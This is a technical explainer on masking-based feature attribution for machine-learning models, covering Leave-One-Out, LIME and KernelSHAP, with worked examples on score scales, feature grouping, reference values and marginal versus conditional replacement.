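# Attributing a model's output to its inputs by masking: Leave-One-Out, LIME and KernelSHAP

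## How masking parts of an input shows what a model relied on

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number. The number is positive for parts that raised the model's score, negative for parts that lowered it, and close to zero for parts that made little difference. Leave-One-Out, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP, or SHapley Additive exPlanations) find these numbers by masking (removing) parts of the input, running the model again and recording how the score changes. None of these methods requires access to the model's internals.

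Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrated the idea with a passenger on the Titanic. The average passenger had a 32% chance of survival, and a classifier put this passenger's chance at 67%. Being female accounted for the whole increase, while travelling third class lowered the chance and being an adult lowered it slightly. The classifier was a naive Bayes model, which treats features as independent, so its formula splits into one term per feature. The formulas for neural networks and large collections of decision trees don't split this way, but masking can produce comparable numbers for them.

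People mostly want these numbers to catch models that are right for the wrong reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94% accurate on messages outside its training set. But the attribution for one message gave much of the credit to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

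Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations change what people believe about a model. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten trusted the model at first, and three still did after seeing which image patches had driven the predictions. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Because the flaw was crude and meant to be found, the experiment is better evidence that attributions can expose a shortcut than that they usually will.

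An attribution describes only the model. If removing "sneeze" from a patient's record lowers a model's flu score, a doctor learns that the model used the word but nothing about what causes flu. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists confusing attribution with causal analysis among the main sources of misreading in high-stakes fields.

### Explaining a model from its answers alone

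Many explanation methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input value. Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which the person who wants the explanation often does not have. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) makes this point about medicine, where a commercial model is often available only through an interface that returns predictions.

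The same holds for many hosted language models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studies typed decision models, a recent kind of language model that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Companies often serve these models through hosted interfaces that expose no gradients, and gradients are also impractical to compute on the compressed copies that people run on their own machines. Masking needs only inputs and outputs. It suits decision models well because they return probabilities directly, in a single pass, so running hundreds of masked queries per input is practical.

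Delaunay notes that earlier audits found models' written explanations often sound plausible but misrepresent the computation behind the answer. Asking a model that can write to explain its answer takes less effort than masking its input, but masking at least shows how the output changes when parts of the input are hidden.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko also made a practical argument for methods that work on any model, before hosted models were common. An organisation that replaces one type of classifier with another can keep the same explanation method, so its staff do not have to learn a new one. They can also compare how two different models handled the same case.

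### Masks, reference values and the value function

The first step in masking is to choose the *feature groups*, which are sets of input elements that the method keeps or removes together. A group might be a word, a sentence, an image patch or several columns of a table. M is the number of groups. Groups are usually larger than the units the model processes, because people have to read the result. For example, a language model may split the blood pressure reading "68/40" into several pieces, and a separate score for each piece would mean little to a doctor.

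A *mask*, written z, is a list of M ones and zeros. A one keeps the corresponding group and a zero removes it. With three groups, the mask (1, 0, 1) keeps the first and third and removes the second. KernelSHAP uses ideas from game theory, where the set of kept groups is called a coalition.

Most models expect a complete input, so the method has to simulate removing a group by putting a *reference value* in its place (Covert and Lee, 2022, *Removal-based explanations*). For an image patch, this might be plain grey. For a table column, it might be the column's average or values drawn from other rows. With text, the method can delete the word instead. The choice of reference value can change the result a good deal.

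The *value function*, v(z), is the model's score on the input masked by z. Evaluating it means masking the input, running the model on the result and recording one number, often the probability of the class the model predicted for the full input. An *attribution*, φᵢ, is the number a method assigns to group i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, wrote down the form that such explanations share:

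g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ zᵢ

The sum runs over the M groups. The constant φ₀ is the formula's score when every group is missing, and each group that the mask keeps adds its φᵢ. LIME and KernelSHAP fit this formula to the model's scores, while Leave-One-Out does no fitting, though its numbers can serve as the φᵢ.

With 20 groups, the formula replaces the value function's scores for 2²⁰ masks, a little over a million, with 21 numbers. This loses no information if each group changes the score by the same amount regardless of which others are present. All three methods then give the same φᵢ, apart from some shrinkage if LIME's fit includes a penalty on large coefficients. The methods give different values when the effect of one group depends on another, which can happen even in a very small example.

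### A three-group example

Suppose a model scores how urgent a patient's note is, and the note contains three word groups. A reports crushing chest pain, B reports a dangerously low blood pressure, and C mentions clammy skin. The model is invented, and its score follows a simple rule:

v = 0.1 + 0.7 (if A or B is present) + 0.1 (if C is present)

Either alarming finding alone produces the 0.7, and having both adds nothing. Three groups give only eight masks, so the whole value function fits in a table.

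| Mask (A, B, C) | Groups kept | Score v |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | none | 0.1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | A | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0) | B | 0.8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | C | 0.2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | A, B | 0.8 |
| (1, 0, 1) | A, C | 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 1) | B, C | 0.9 |
| (1, 1, 1) | A, B, C | 0.9 |

The score rises by 0.8 between the empty note and the full one, and we need to divide that rise among A, B and C. C gets 0.1, since it adds that much to any combination of the others. The remaining 0.7 is harder to divide because either A or B is enough to produce it, so neither is necessary when the other is present.

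No additive formula reproduces the table exactly. To match the rows for none, A and B, the formula would need φ₀ = 0.1 and an attribution of 0.7 for each of A and B. It would then give 1.5 for A and B together, but the model gives 0.8. Any set of three attributions can therefore only summarize the table, and someone has to choose what the summary should preserve.

Leave-One-Out compares the score of the full note with the scores of the three masks that remove exactly one group. LIME samples masks, gives more weight to those that keep most of the note, and fits the additive formula to their scores. KernelSHAP fits the same formula with different weights, chosen so that each coefficient is a Shapley value, which is the change in score from adding the group, averaged over every order of adding the groups.

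### From grey squares to a common framework

The puzzle of A and B is older than LIME and SHAP. Štrumbelj and Kononenko posed it with the expression (1 OR 1), in which either value alone guarantees the result. Two general explanation methods already existed in 2008, and both perturbed one feature at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko objected that this gives wrong results when features are redundant. They proposed examining every subset of features and using the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game, to divide the credit. Because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, they estimated the values by sampling.

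Researchers working on images and text meanwhile used simpler forms of removal. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier located the object in a picture or just used its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". This procedure, called occlusion, is Leave-One-Out applied to image patches.

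*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) did much the same with words, erasing one at a time from film reviews and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some words received negative scores because the model did better without them. For example, one review called a film "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and erasing "bonehead" helped the model classify the review as positive. Negative scores like this were useful for finding errors, because they identified words that the model had interpreted too literally.

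Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME earlier in 2016. They removed many random combinations of input parts, rather than one part at a time as in occlusion and erasure, and fitted a small linear model to the results. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, used the additive formula, and proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable. They also introduced KernelSHAP, which computes those values with a LIME-style regression.

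Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, then widened the family to 26 methods. What unites them is that each one measures the effect of removing groups of features. The authors connect this to an old habit of reasoning, in which one judges a factor's importance by imagining the situation without it. In their framework three choices fix a method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises the changes. Their classification of the methods discussed here looks like this:

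| Method | Removal | Behaviour explained | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets features to zero | One prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| LIME for images | Inserts default values, such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of an additive model |
| LIME for tables | Draws substitutes that depend on the original value | One prediction | Coefficients of an additive model |
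| KernelSHAP | Averages over values from background data | One prediction | Shapley values |

Because the choices are independent, Covert and colleagues could combine them freely to build and compare more than 60 new methods. When LIME and KernelSHAP give different answers for the same prediction, the disagreement may come entirely from how each program fills in missing features, not from the regression. In the three-group example, the removal rule and the behaviour together determine v and are already settled, so any difference between the methods' answers must come from the summary.

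Later work has made the framework more exact. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) proves that every removal-based attribution amounts to a rule for dividing credit in some cooperative game, even if the method was designed without game theory in mind. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) arranges methods by how strongly the removal rule depends on the distribution of the data, and by how much of a joint effect, such as the overlap between A and B, is included in a single feature's score.

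## Choosing the score, the feature groups and the reference value

Leave-One-Out, LIME and KernelSHAP all require the user to choose, before running them, which number to use as the score v(z), which parts of the input to group together, and what to replace a group with when the mask removes it.

### Scores for classifiers

When the score is the probability of the predicted class, that class has to stay fixed as the masks change. Suppose a triage model gives "immediate" a probability of 0.90, but gives "non-urgent" 0.90 when one sentence is removed. An attribution should record the sharp drop in the probability of "immediate", but the model's top probability is 0.90 both times and would not show the change. Delaunay found that the confidence value that Ollama, a program for running models locally, returns with each decision is only a rescaling of the top probability, so it would not show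 the change either.

The wording of the question also affects the score. When Delaunay asked decision models "Does the patient require immediate care?", every model with at least 3 billion parameters answered yes for all patients who needed resuscitation and for 72% to 100% of those who were urgent but stable. The five larger models he retested stopped answering yes for the urgent patients once the question named the resuscitation level and ruled out the others. An attribution for the loose question therefore explains a different decision from an attribution for the strict one. Sending several questions in one request can also change the answers (15% of them for one model), so each masked input should be sent with the same single question.

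A model that writes text can also supply class probabilities if its interface returns the probabilities of possible next tokens. Delaunay labelled the answer options with letters, asked for one token and rescaled the letters' probabilities to sum to 1. The interface listed only the 20 most likely tokens. For one of the two models, at least one letter was missing from that list on 10% of queries, so he had to give any missing letter an arbitrary low value.

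### Saturation and log-odds

Probabilities are easy to read, but near 0 and 1 they change little even when the evidence changes a lot. Decision models often give their top answer a probability above 0.95. Delaunay describes a case in which two cues support the same answer, and removing one lowers the model's internal evidence from +4.5 to +2.8 in log-odds. The probability falls by only 0.046, from 0.989 to 0.943. If the model had started at 0.70, the same loss of 1.7 in log-odds would have lowered the probability by 0.40, to 0.30.

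Explaining the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), instead of p solves this problem. Both cases then show a loss of 1.7. A change in log-odds multiplies the odds, so here the odds fall from 90 to 1 to about 16 to 1. With more than two classes, the log-odds can compare the predicted class with all the others combined. Converting recorded probabilities doesn't require calling the model again, and the SHAP library offers the conversion as a standard option.

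Log-odds need a limit at each end because a reported probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, and a single mask with such a probability makes the regressions in LIME and KernelSHAP impossible to solve. Probabilities very close to 0 or 1 are also a problem, because log-odds magnify small differences between them. For example, 0.0001 and 0.00000001 both amount to "almost never", but they are as far apart in log-odds as 0.5 and 0.9999. Delaunay therefore clipped probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which keeps the log-odds within about ±9.2. His word rankings did not change when he moved the lower limit anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.001, with the upper limit to match. Even with clipping, a fully masked input with a probability near zero has log-odds close to the lower limit and can strongly affect the fit.

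In the three-group example, C's share of the rise in score depends on the scale. In probability, the score rises by 0.8 between the empty note and the full one, and C accounts for 0.1 of that, or 12.5%. In log-odds, the score rises from −2.20 to +2.20, and C accounts for 0.81 of the 4.39, or 18%. Neither figure is more correct, since they are shares of different quantities.

However, log-odds do not help separate A from B. The invented model gives the same score for A, for B and for both together, so the second finding adds no evidence on any scale. Converting to log-odds helps when a second finding does add evidence but the probability barely changes because it is already close to 0 or 1.

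The right scale depends on what the reader will do with the numbers. Probability suits someone who acts on a probability threshold or has to explain a decision to a patient, while log-odds suit someone who wants to find every cue behind a very confident answer. Delaunay found no consistent benefit from log-odds on ordinary text.

### Scores for generated text

When a model writes a free response, there is no fixed list of classes. If the interface reveals token probabilities, the usual approach is to keep the response that the model wrote for the full prompt and measure how likely the model finds that same response under each masked prompt:

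v(z) = Σₜ ln p(yₜ | prompt masked by z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is token t of the response, and the sum is the response's log-likelihood. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the sum from −12 to −20, the response has become about 3,000 times less likely. The model doesn't generate any new text, so the comparison has no sampling randomness. To explain a single claim in the response, we can sum over only the tokens of the sentence that makes it.

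The score has two weaknesses. First, it depends on exact wording, so it can fall even when the model would still give the same answer in other words. Second, each token's probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the response. After "acute myocardial", the word "infarction" is nearly certain whatever the prompt contains, so the prompt gets little credit for it.

When an interface returns only text, the remaining option is to generate a new response for every mask and measure how similar it is to the original. TokenSHAP, a 2024 method that Delaunay describes, does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Generating text for every mask is slow, and hosted models may answer the same prompt differently from one call to the next. Generating several responses to the unmasked prompt first shows how much the score varies by chance. Similarity is also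 a crude measure of content, since "give the drug" and "do not give the drug" can have similar embeddings even though they are opposite instructions.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids token probabilities and repeated generation. The method trains a separate network on one model's prompts and responses to score how well a prompt fits a response. A second network then learns from those scores which prompt sentences matter for a chosen part of the response. After training, an explanation needs no calls to the language model. The attribution is only as good as the networks' imitation of that model, which a reader cannot check from the attribution itself.

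### Feature groups in text and images

Language models process text as subwords, which are words or pieces of words. Delaunay grouped subwords into whole words, partly because the models he compared split text in three incompatible ways. To check whether this lost anything, he compared the comprehensiveness of word and subword attributions on 100 inputs to one small model. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in probability when one removes the top-ranked parts of the input. For each attribution method, the two figures were within 0.03 of each other, so grouping by word lost very little on this measure.

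Rezaee and colleagues go further and use whole sentences as features. They argue that a single word is often ambiguous, whereas a sentence expresses a complete thought. Removing a whole sentence also usually leaves the remaining text grammatical. The drawback is that everything in a sentence shares one attribution. For example, "No fever, but crushing chest pain since noon" contains a reassuring finding and an alarming one. If the two move the score in opposite directions, the sentence may look unimportant.

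Larger feature groups greatly reduce the computation. A note of 60 words in six sentences has more than a billion billion possible masks if each word is a feature, but only 64 if each sentence is. An analyst could first find the sentences that matter and then mask the words inside them.

In images, a single pixel carries almost no information, so the groups have to be patches. These can be squares of a regular grid or *superpixels*, irregular patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, whose borders tend to follow the outlines of objects. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested how much the choice of patches matters. They ran more than 300 combinations of grouping, sampling and attribution formula on 1,000 photographs and three image classifiers. They graded each attribution by covering the image step by step, once starting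 with the pixels rated least important and once with those rated most important. With a good attribution, the predicted class's probability stays high in the first case and falls quickly in the second. The grade is the difference between the average probabilities in the two cases.

Replacing a 7 × 7 grid with about 49 superpixels raised the average grade from 15.0% to 17.4% for LIME's formula and from 14.6% to 17.5% for KernelSHAP's. With the same grouping, the two formulas differed by less than half a percentage point. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that comparisons of complete methods may credit the formula for improvements that come from the segmentation. The grade reflects how well an attribution matches the classifier's behaviour, and they note that nobody knows whether attributions with higher grades are more useful to people.

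### Feature groups in tables

Treating each column of a table as its own group can be misleading, because several columns often measure nearly the same thing. A bank's records might describe income in four ways, as salary, tax paid, average deposits and a credit agency's estimate. Suppose a model relies on income for 0.20 of its score and on age for 0.08. If a method divides income's 0.20 evenly among the four columns, each gets 0.05 and age ranks first. With Leave-One-Out, income can appear not to matter at all, because removing one column doesn't change the score if the other three make up for it.

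Grouping the four columns solves both problems, because the mask then removes all information about income at once. Grouping also helps with columns that only make sense together, such as the yes/no columns that encode a single choice of region.

In the three-group example, A and B are both alarming findings, so we can treat them as one group. This leaves four masks, with scores of 0.1 for the empty note, 0.8 for the findings alone, 0.2 for C alone and 0.9 for both groups. The additive formula now fits exactly, with 0.7 for the findings and 0.1 for C, and Leave-One-Out, an unpenalised LIME fit and KernelSHAP all return those numbers. However, we can no longer tell from the attribution whether the model used the chest pain, the blood pressure or both, or that either would have been enough. Effects inside a group can also cancel, so a group with an attribution near zero may still contain columns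 that matter a great deal.

### What stands in for a removed group

The simplest reference value is zero. Zero is an ordinary value in a column rescaled to have an average of zero, but in a column of raw heart rates it means the patient's heart has stopped. In an image, zero may mean black. Replacing an already black patch with black changes nothing, so the patch gets no credit even if the model used it to recognise the object.

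Using the column average or the average colour of the training images avoids extreme values. Blurring a patch keeps its rough colour and removes the detail. Covert and colleagues also list methods that extend the neighbouring pixels over the gap or fill it with a generative model. Sarpong and Commey add references suited to a particular kind of data, such as a paraphrase for a sentence.

Every attribution is relative to a reference value. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a risk score for each heartbeat per minute, and a patient's heart rate is 100. The attribution to heart rate is 0.25 if the reference is 75, the average in the clinic, and 0.40 if it is 60, a typical resting rate for a fit person. Both values are correct for their reference, so whoever reports an attribution should also report the reference.

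A single reference value can also be unrepresentative. For example, a model might output 1 if a patient's temperature is above 39 °C and 0 otherwise, in a clinic where one patient in ten has such a fever. Using the average temperature as the reference value gives an output of 0. Drawing temperatures from a background dataset of real patients and averaging the outputs gives 0.1, which represents the clinic's patients better. KernelSHAP normally uses this second method, which requires one model call per background row for every mask.

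Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put these options into one formula:

v(z) = average of f(kept values, replacement values), with the replacements drawn from a distribution q

With a fixed reference, q always returns the same value. With a background dataset, replacement can be *marginal*, where q's output doesn't depend on the values that the mask keeps, or *conditional*, where q returns only values that are plausible alongside the kept ones.

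### An example with two correlated columns

Suppose a table has two columns, heart rate and breathing rate, each measured in standard deviations from the average patient. Both follow bell curves, and their correlation is 0.8. The model returns the heart rate as its score and does not use the breathing rate. A patient is 2 standard deviations above average on both.

When the mask keeps only the breathing rate, marginal replacement draws heart rates from all patients, and these average 0. Conditional replacement draws them only from patients who breathe as fast as this one. For bell-shaped data with these units, their average heart rate is the correlation times the breathing rate, or 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

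| Columns kept | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| heart rate | 2 | 2 |
| breathing rate | 0 | 1.6 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley value averages a column's effect over the two possible orders of adding the columns. With marginal replacement, heart rate adds 2 in either order and breathing rate adds nothing, so the attributions are 2 and 0. With conditional replacement, heart rate adds 2 if it comes first but only 0.4 if it comes second, which averages to 1.2. Breathing rate adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.8, so these attributions also sum to 2.

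Leave-One-Out uses only the last step. It attributes 2 to heart rate with marginal replacement and 0.4 with conditional replacement, and it attributes 0 to breathing rate with both.

### The dispute over marginal and conditional replacement

The two approaches agree only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note, and features in real data rarely are. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr* that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement but proposed estimating them with marginal replacement. Most software still uses marginal replacement, so two people who both report "SHAP values" may mean different quantities.

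Janzing and colleagues argued for marginal replacement in 2019, on causal grounds. Explaining a model means asking what its output would be if someone set its inputs to other values. Heart and breathing rates are correlated because of how bodies work, but the model takes them as separate inputs, so either can change without the other. On this view, the 0.8 that conditional replacement gives to breathing rate is an error, because changing that column cannot affect the score.

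Defenders of conditional replacement want to know how much we can learn about the prediction from each observation. Someone who knows only that a patient is breathing fast can already expect a high score, so the breathing rate is informative. Jullum and colleagues say that marginal replacement is known to mislead when columns depend strongly on each other, partly because it runs the model on combinations of values that do not occur. Covert and colleagues argue that if v(z) is to be the model's prediction from partial information, only conditional replacement is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

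Lin and colleagues examine the case where two models agree on all real data. For example, the second column may be an exact copy of the first, with one model using the original and the other using the copy. Both models then give every real patient the same score. Marginal replacement credits the original with 2 in the first model and the copy with 2 in the second, while conditional replacement gives each column 1 in both models. Someone who cares only about predictions for real patients may prefer identical explanations for identical predictions, but an engineer who wants to know what happens if one sensor fails needs the explanations to differ.

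Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart the value functions of two models can be:

gap in v(z) ≤ Q × d + 2B × (1 − Q)

Here d is the largest difference between the models on realistic inputs, Q is the share of filled-in inputs that are realistic, and B is the largest size a prediction can have. For two classifiers with d = 0.01 and B = 1, the gap is at most 0.01 if every filled-in input is realistic, and at most 0.209 if one in ten is not. Conditional replacement keeps Q at 1 when the distribution is known exactly.

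Conditional replacement can also be unstable, because a small change in a kept value can shift the whole distribution of plausible replacements, and therefore the score. For normally distributed data, Lin and colleagues give a constant that limits how fast the distribution can shift as the kept values change. In the example of the two rates, the constant is about 1.05 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 5 at a correlation of 0.99. The limit is therefore loosest for nearly duplicate columns, which are the usual reason for choosing conditional replacement.

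The conditional distribution is also hard to estimate, because few background patients will match the kept values closely. The shapr package, written for R and usable from Python, offers several approaches:

- It can assume bell-shaped data and use the formula from the example.
- It can give more weight to training rows that resemble the input on the kept columns.
- It can fit decision trees or a neural network that generate plausible replacements.
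- It can train a regression model to predict the original model's output from the kept columns alone, since the best such prediction is the conditional average itself.

Some of these approaches need a separate fit for nearly every possible mask, while others use one fit for all masks. Jullum and colleagues compare the approaches by measuring how far each estimated v(z) is from the model's full prediction, averaged over masks and inputs. This measure ranks the approaches, but its lowest achievable value is unknown, so it does not show how close the best one is to the true v(z).

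Specifying the question settles much of the dispute between marginal and conditional replacement. Marginal replacement is better for finding out whether a model uses a particular column, because a column that the model ignores always gets zero. Conditional replacement is better for finding out which of a patient's measurements are evidence for the prediction. A person's ethnicity can get conditional credit even if the model does not use it, and the model may use postcode as a proxy for ethnicity even when ethnicity's marginal score is zero.

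### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Marginal replacement can combine a newborn's age with an adult's weight. A photograph with a grey square in it or a sentence with half its words missing is just as unnatural. Researchers call such inputs *off-distribution*. The model wasn't trained to handle them, so its scores on them may be close to arbitrary, and the attribution combines those scores with all the others.

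Supporters of marginal replacement can reply that a model's behaviour on odd inputs is still part of its behaviour, and that a deployed system may well receive such inputs. This is a fair point when testing how robust a model is, but it is less convincing when explaining a routine decision.

Another reply is to stay close to the real input. Leave-One-Out removes only one group at a time, so most of the input remains intact, and LIME gives less weight to masks that remove a lot. KernelSHAP, however, always includes the empty input, which is usually the least natural input of all. Delaunay suggests replacing the empty text with neutral text from the same field.

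A more thorough solution is to train models to handle missing values. Some methods that Covert and colleagues catalogue train a separate model for each subset of features, and others hide features at random during training. Both approaches require the training data, and they explain the newly trained models instead of the one already in use. The other solutions choose more plausible replacements, as conditional sampling does for tabular data.

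Whatever the replacement, a model can behave differently on masked inputs than on real ones, so attributions alone cannot certify it.

### Deleting, masking or rewriting words

For text, the two quick options are to delete a word or replace it with a mask placeholder, a special token that older language models such as BERT learn to fill in during training. The placeholder keeps the other words in their positions, but it isn't in the pre-training data of models that learn only by predicting the next word.

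Delaunay compared the two on a small decision model of this second kind, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. He ranked the words with KernelSHAP on the log-odds scale and measured comprehensiveness. The probability dropped by an average of 0.664 when he deleted the top words and 0.598 when he replaced them with the placeholder.

For words in random order, the drop instead rose from 0.195 with deletion to 0.297 with placeholders. Replacing unimportant words therefore caused a larger drop than deleting them, which suggests that the model reacted to the placeholder itself. The ranking's advantage over random order shrank from 0.47 to 0.30. This does not show that placeholders produce worse attributions, because Delaunay computed the ranking by deletion in both cases. A ranking computed with placeholders might have done better in the placeholder test.

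Deletion can also leave broken text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". Its method asks a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps with new words and leave the kept words unchanged. Each mask produces one text, and each explanation uses 20 texts. For half of them, Claude is told to fill the gaps so that the predicted label stays the same. For the other half, it is told to push the text towards a different label without using synonyms of the important words it replaces. LIME then fits its regression to the results.

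Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly. They compared the attributions with the words human annotators had marked as important. The score in the table is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with deletion | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
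| SHAP with deletion | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The improvement over LIME is between 34% and 135%, but the largest gains come from tasks on which LIME did far worse than chance. Where LIME scored 0.255, reversing its ranking would have given 0.745, higher than any method in the table, so something more specific than noisy text must have gone wrong there. The improvement over SHAP, which also deletes words, is smaller, at 10% to 29%.

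These scores measure plausibility, because they compare attributions with human judgement and not with the classifier's behaviour. Fluent replacements could bring attributions closer to human judgement, but the instructions to the language model could also do this on their own. The language model is instructed to keep or change the label, so the texts it writes depend on which words it associates with that label. If it replaces "terrible" with "wonderful", the classifier's score changes because of the new word as well as the loss of the old one.

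Without such instructions, a language model that fills the gap fluently would be doing something similar to conditional replacement, with the same ambiguity. Given only the second half of "The film was wonderful and I loved every minute", the model will probably replace "wonderful" with another word of praise. The classifier's score would hardly change, so "wonderful" would get little credit even if the classifier relied on it.

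The choice of language model also affects the score, which fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on film reviews when GPT-4.1 replaced Claude. Mihaila and colleagues also tested an earlier method, LLiMe, which paraphrases the text freely instead of filling gaps. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech examples, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

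## Removing one feature group at a time with Leave-One-Out

Leave-One-Out is the simplest of the three methods. It removes each feature group in turn, with all the others in place, and records how far the score falls:

φᵢ = v(all groups) − v(all groups except i)

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its score for the chosen class.
2. Replace the first group with its reference value, leave everything else unchanged, and record the new score for the same class.
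3. Subtract the new score from the full score.
4. Put the group back and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the others.

Leave-One-Out takes M + 1 model calls, which is seven for a note split into six sentences and 61 for one split into 60 words. With a background dataset, each removal takes one call per row.

The formula uses only M + 1 masks and the procedure evaluates all of them, so the result is exact. Leave-One-Out doesn't require choosing a sample size, proximity kernel or penalty. If the model is deterministic, repeating the procedure with the same score, groups and reference value gives the same numbers.

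Each number measures how much the score would change if only that group were missing. A hospital might want to know this after a blood pressure monitor fails, to find out whether the missing reading would have changed a triage decision. Which findings made the patient's note look urgent is a different question, and it can have a very different answer.

### Results on the three-group example

The full note in the example scores 0.9. If we remove the chest pain (A), the low blood pressure (B) still adds the 0.7, so the score stays at 0.9 and A gets 0. B gets 0 for the same reason. Removing the clammy skin (C) lowers the score to 0.8, so C gets 0.1. Only C, the weakest of the three findings, seems to matter, even though removing A and B together would lower the score to 0.2.

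Now suppose the model adds the 0.7 only when both alarming findings are present:

v = 0.1 + 0.7 (if A and B are both present) + 0.1 (if C is present)

The full note still scores 0.9 and the empty note 0.1, but the attributions change completely.

| Group removed | Score left, "A or B" | Attribution | Score left, "A and B" | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
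| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sum | | 0.1 | | 1.5 |

Under both rules, the model's output rises by 0.8 from the empty note to the full one. Leave-One-Out's attributions add up to only 0.1 under the first rule, because the method undercounts redundant groups. Under the second rule they add up to 1.5, because removing either finding loses the whole 0.7 and the method counts that loss twice. If the model needed three findings together, Leave-One-Out would count the loss three times.

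Calling the model once more, on the fully masked input, shows how much the output really rises when all the groups are restored. Comparing this rise with the sum of the Leave-One-Out scores gives a rough check. A sum far below the rise suggests that some groups are redundant, and a sum far above it suggests that some groups work only together. A matching sum doesn't rule out either problem, since the two errors can cancel.

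Covert and colleagues compare Leave-One-Out with the Shapley value and find that it lacks only one of the properties they list, efficiency, which would make the attributions sum to the rise. Leave-One-Out gives equal attributions to groups with equal effects, and zero to a group that never changes the score. But a group that gets zero may still be able to change the score a great deal, as A and B both can under the first rule.

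The opposite method adds one group at a time to the empty input. In the example, this method assigns A and B 0.7 each under the "or" rule and 0 each under the "and" rule, so its errors are the reverse of Leave-One-Out's. Running both methods takes 2M + 2 model calls. If a group gets different scores from the two methods, its effect depends on which other groups are present.

Leave-One-Out is also a special case of fitting the additive formula. Covert and colleagues prove that its attributions are the coefficients of a fit to only the full input and the M masks that each remove one group. Under the "or" rule, this fit is 0.8 + 0.1 (if C is present). It matches the model exactly on those four masks, but it gives the empty note 0.8, while the model gives it 0.1. The attributions therefore describe the model only for inputs with at most one group removed.

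### Occlusion and erasure

Zeiler and Fergus tested occlusion, the early image version of Leave-One-Out, and also identified the feature map (a set of units that detect the same pattern) that responded most strongly to each picture. In a photograph of a car, this feature map responded to text on the car, but covering a wheel changed the probability of the correct class most. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the prediction depended on a dog. A network can therefore detect something strongly without relying on it for the prediction, and occlusion measures how much the prediction relies on each part of the image.

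Li and colleagues erased parts of a network's internal representation as well as words. The networks received each word as a vector of 50 numbers, and the researchers set these numbers to zero one at a time. With GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, a single position dominated almost every task. When they deleted that position and retrained the network, a second position became dominant. Deleting both and retraining spread the importance over many positions and did not reduce accuracy.

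A high Leave-One-Out score shows that a particular trained model depends on a feature, but not that the task requires it. Someone who wants to know whether a hospital could stop collecting a measurement would have to retrain the model without it.

Li and colleagues also found that scores were generally lower and more even in a network's later layers, where many units share the same information. This is the same problem as with A and B, but with many more units.

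### Information that appears more than once

Long documents often state the same fact in several places. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked 154 questions from a benchmark of long illustrated documents in which annotators had marked the evidence for each answer. For 19.5% of the questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the marked evidence. In a larger sample, this was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports, which tend to give the same figure in several statements.

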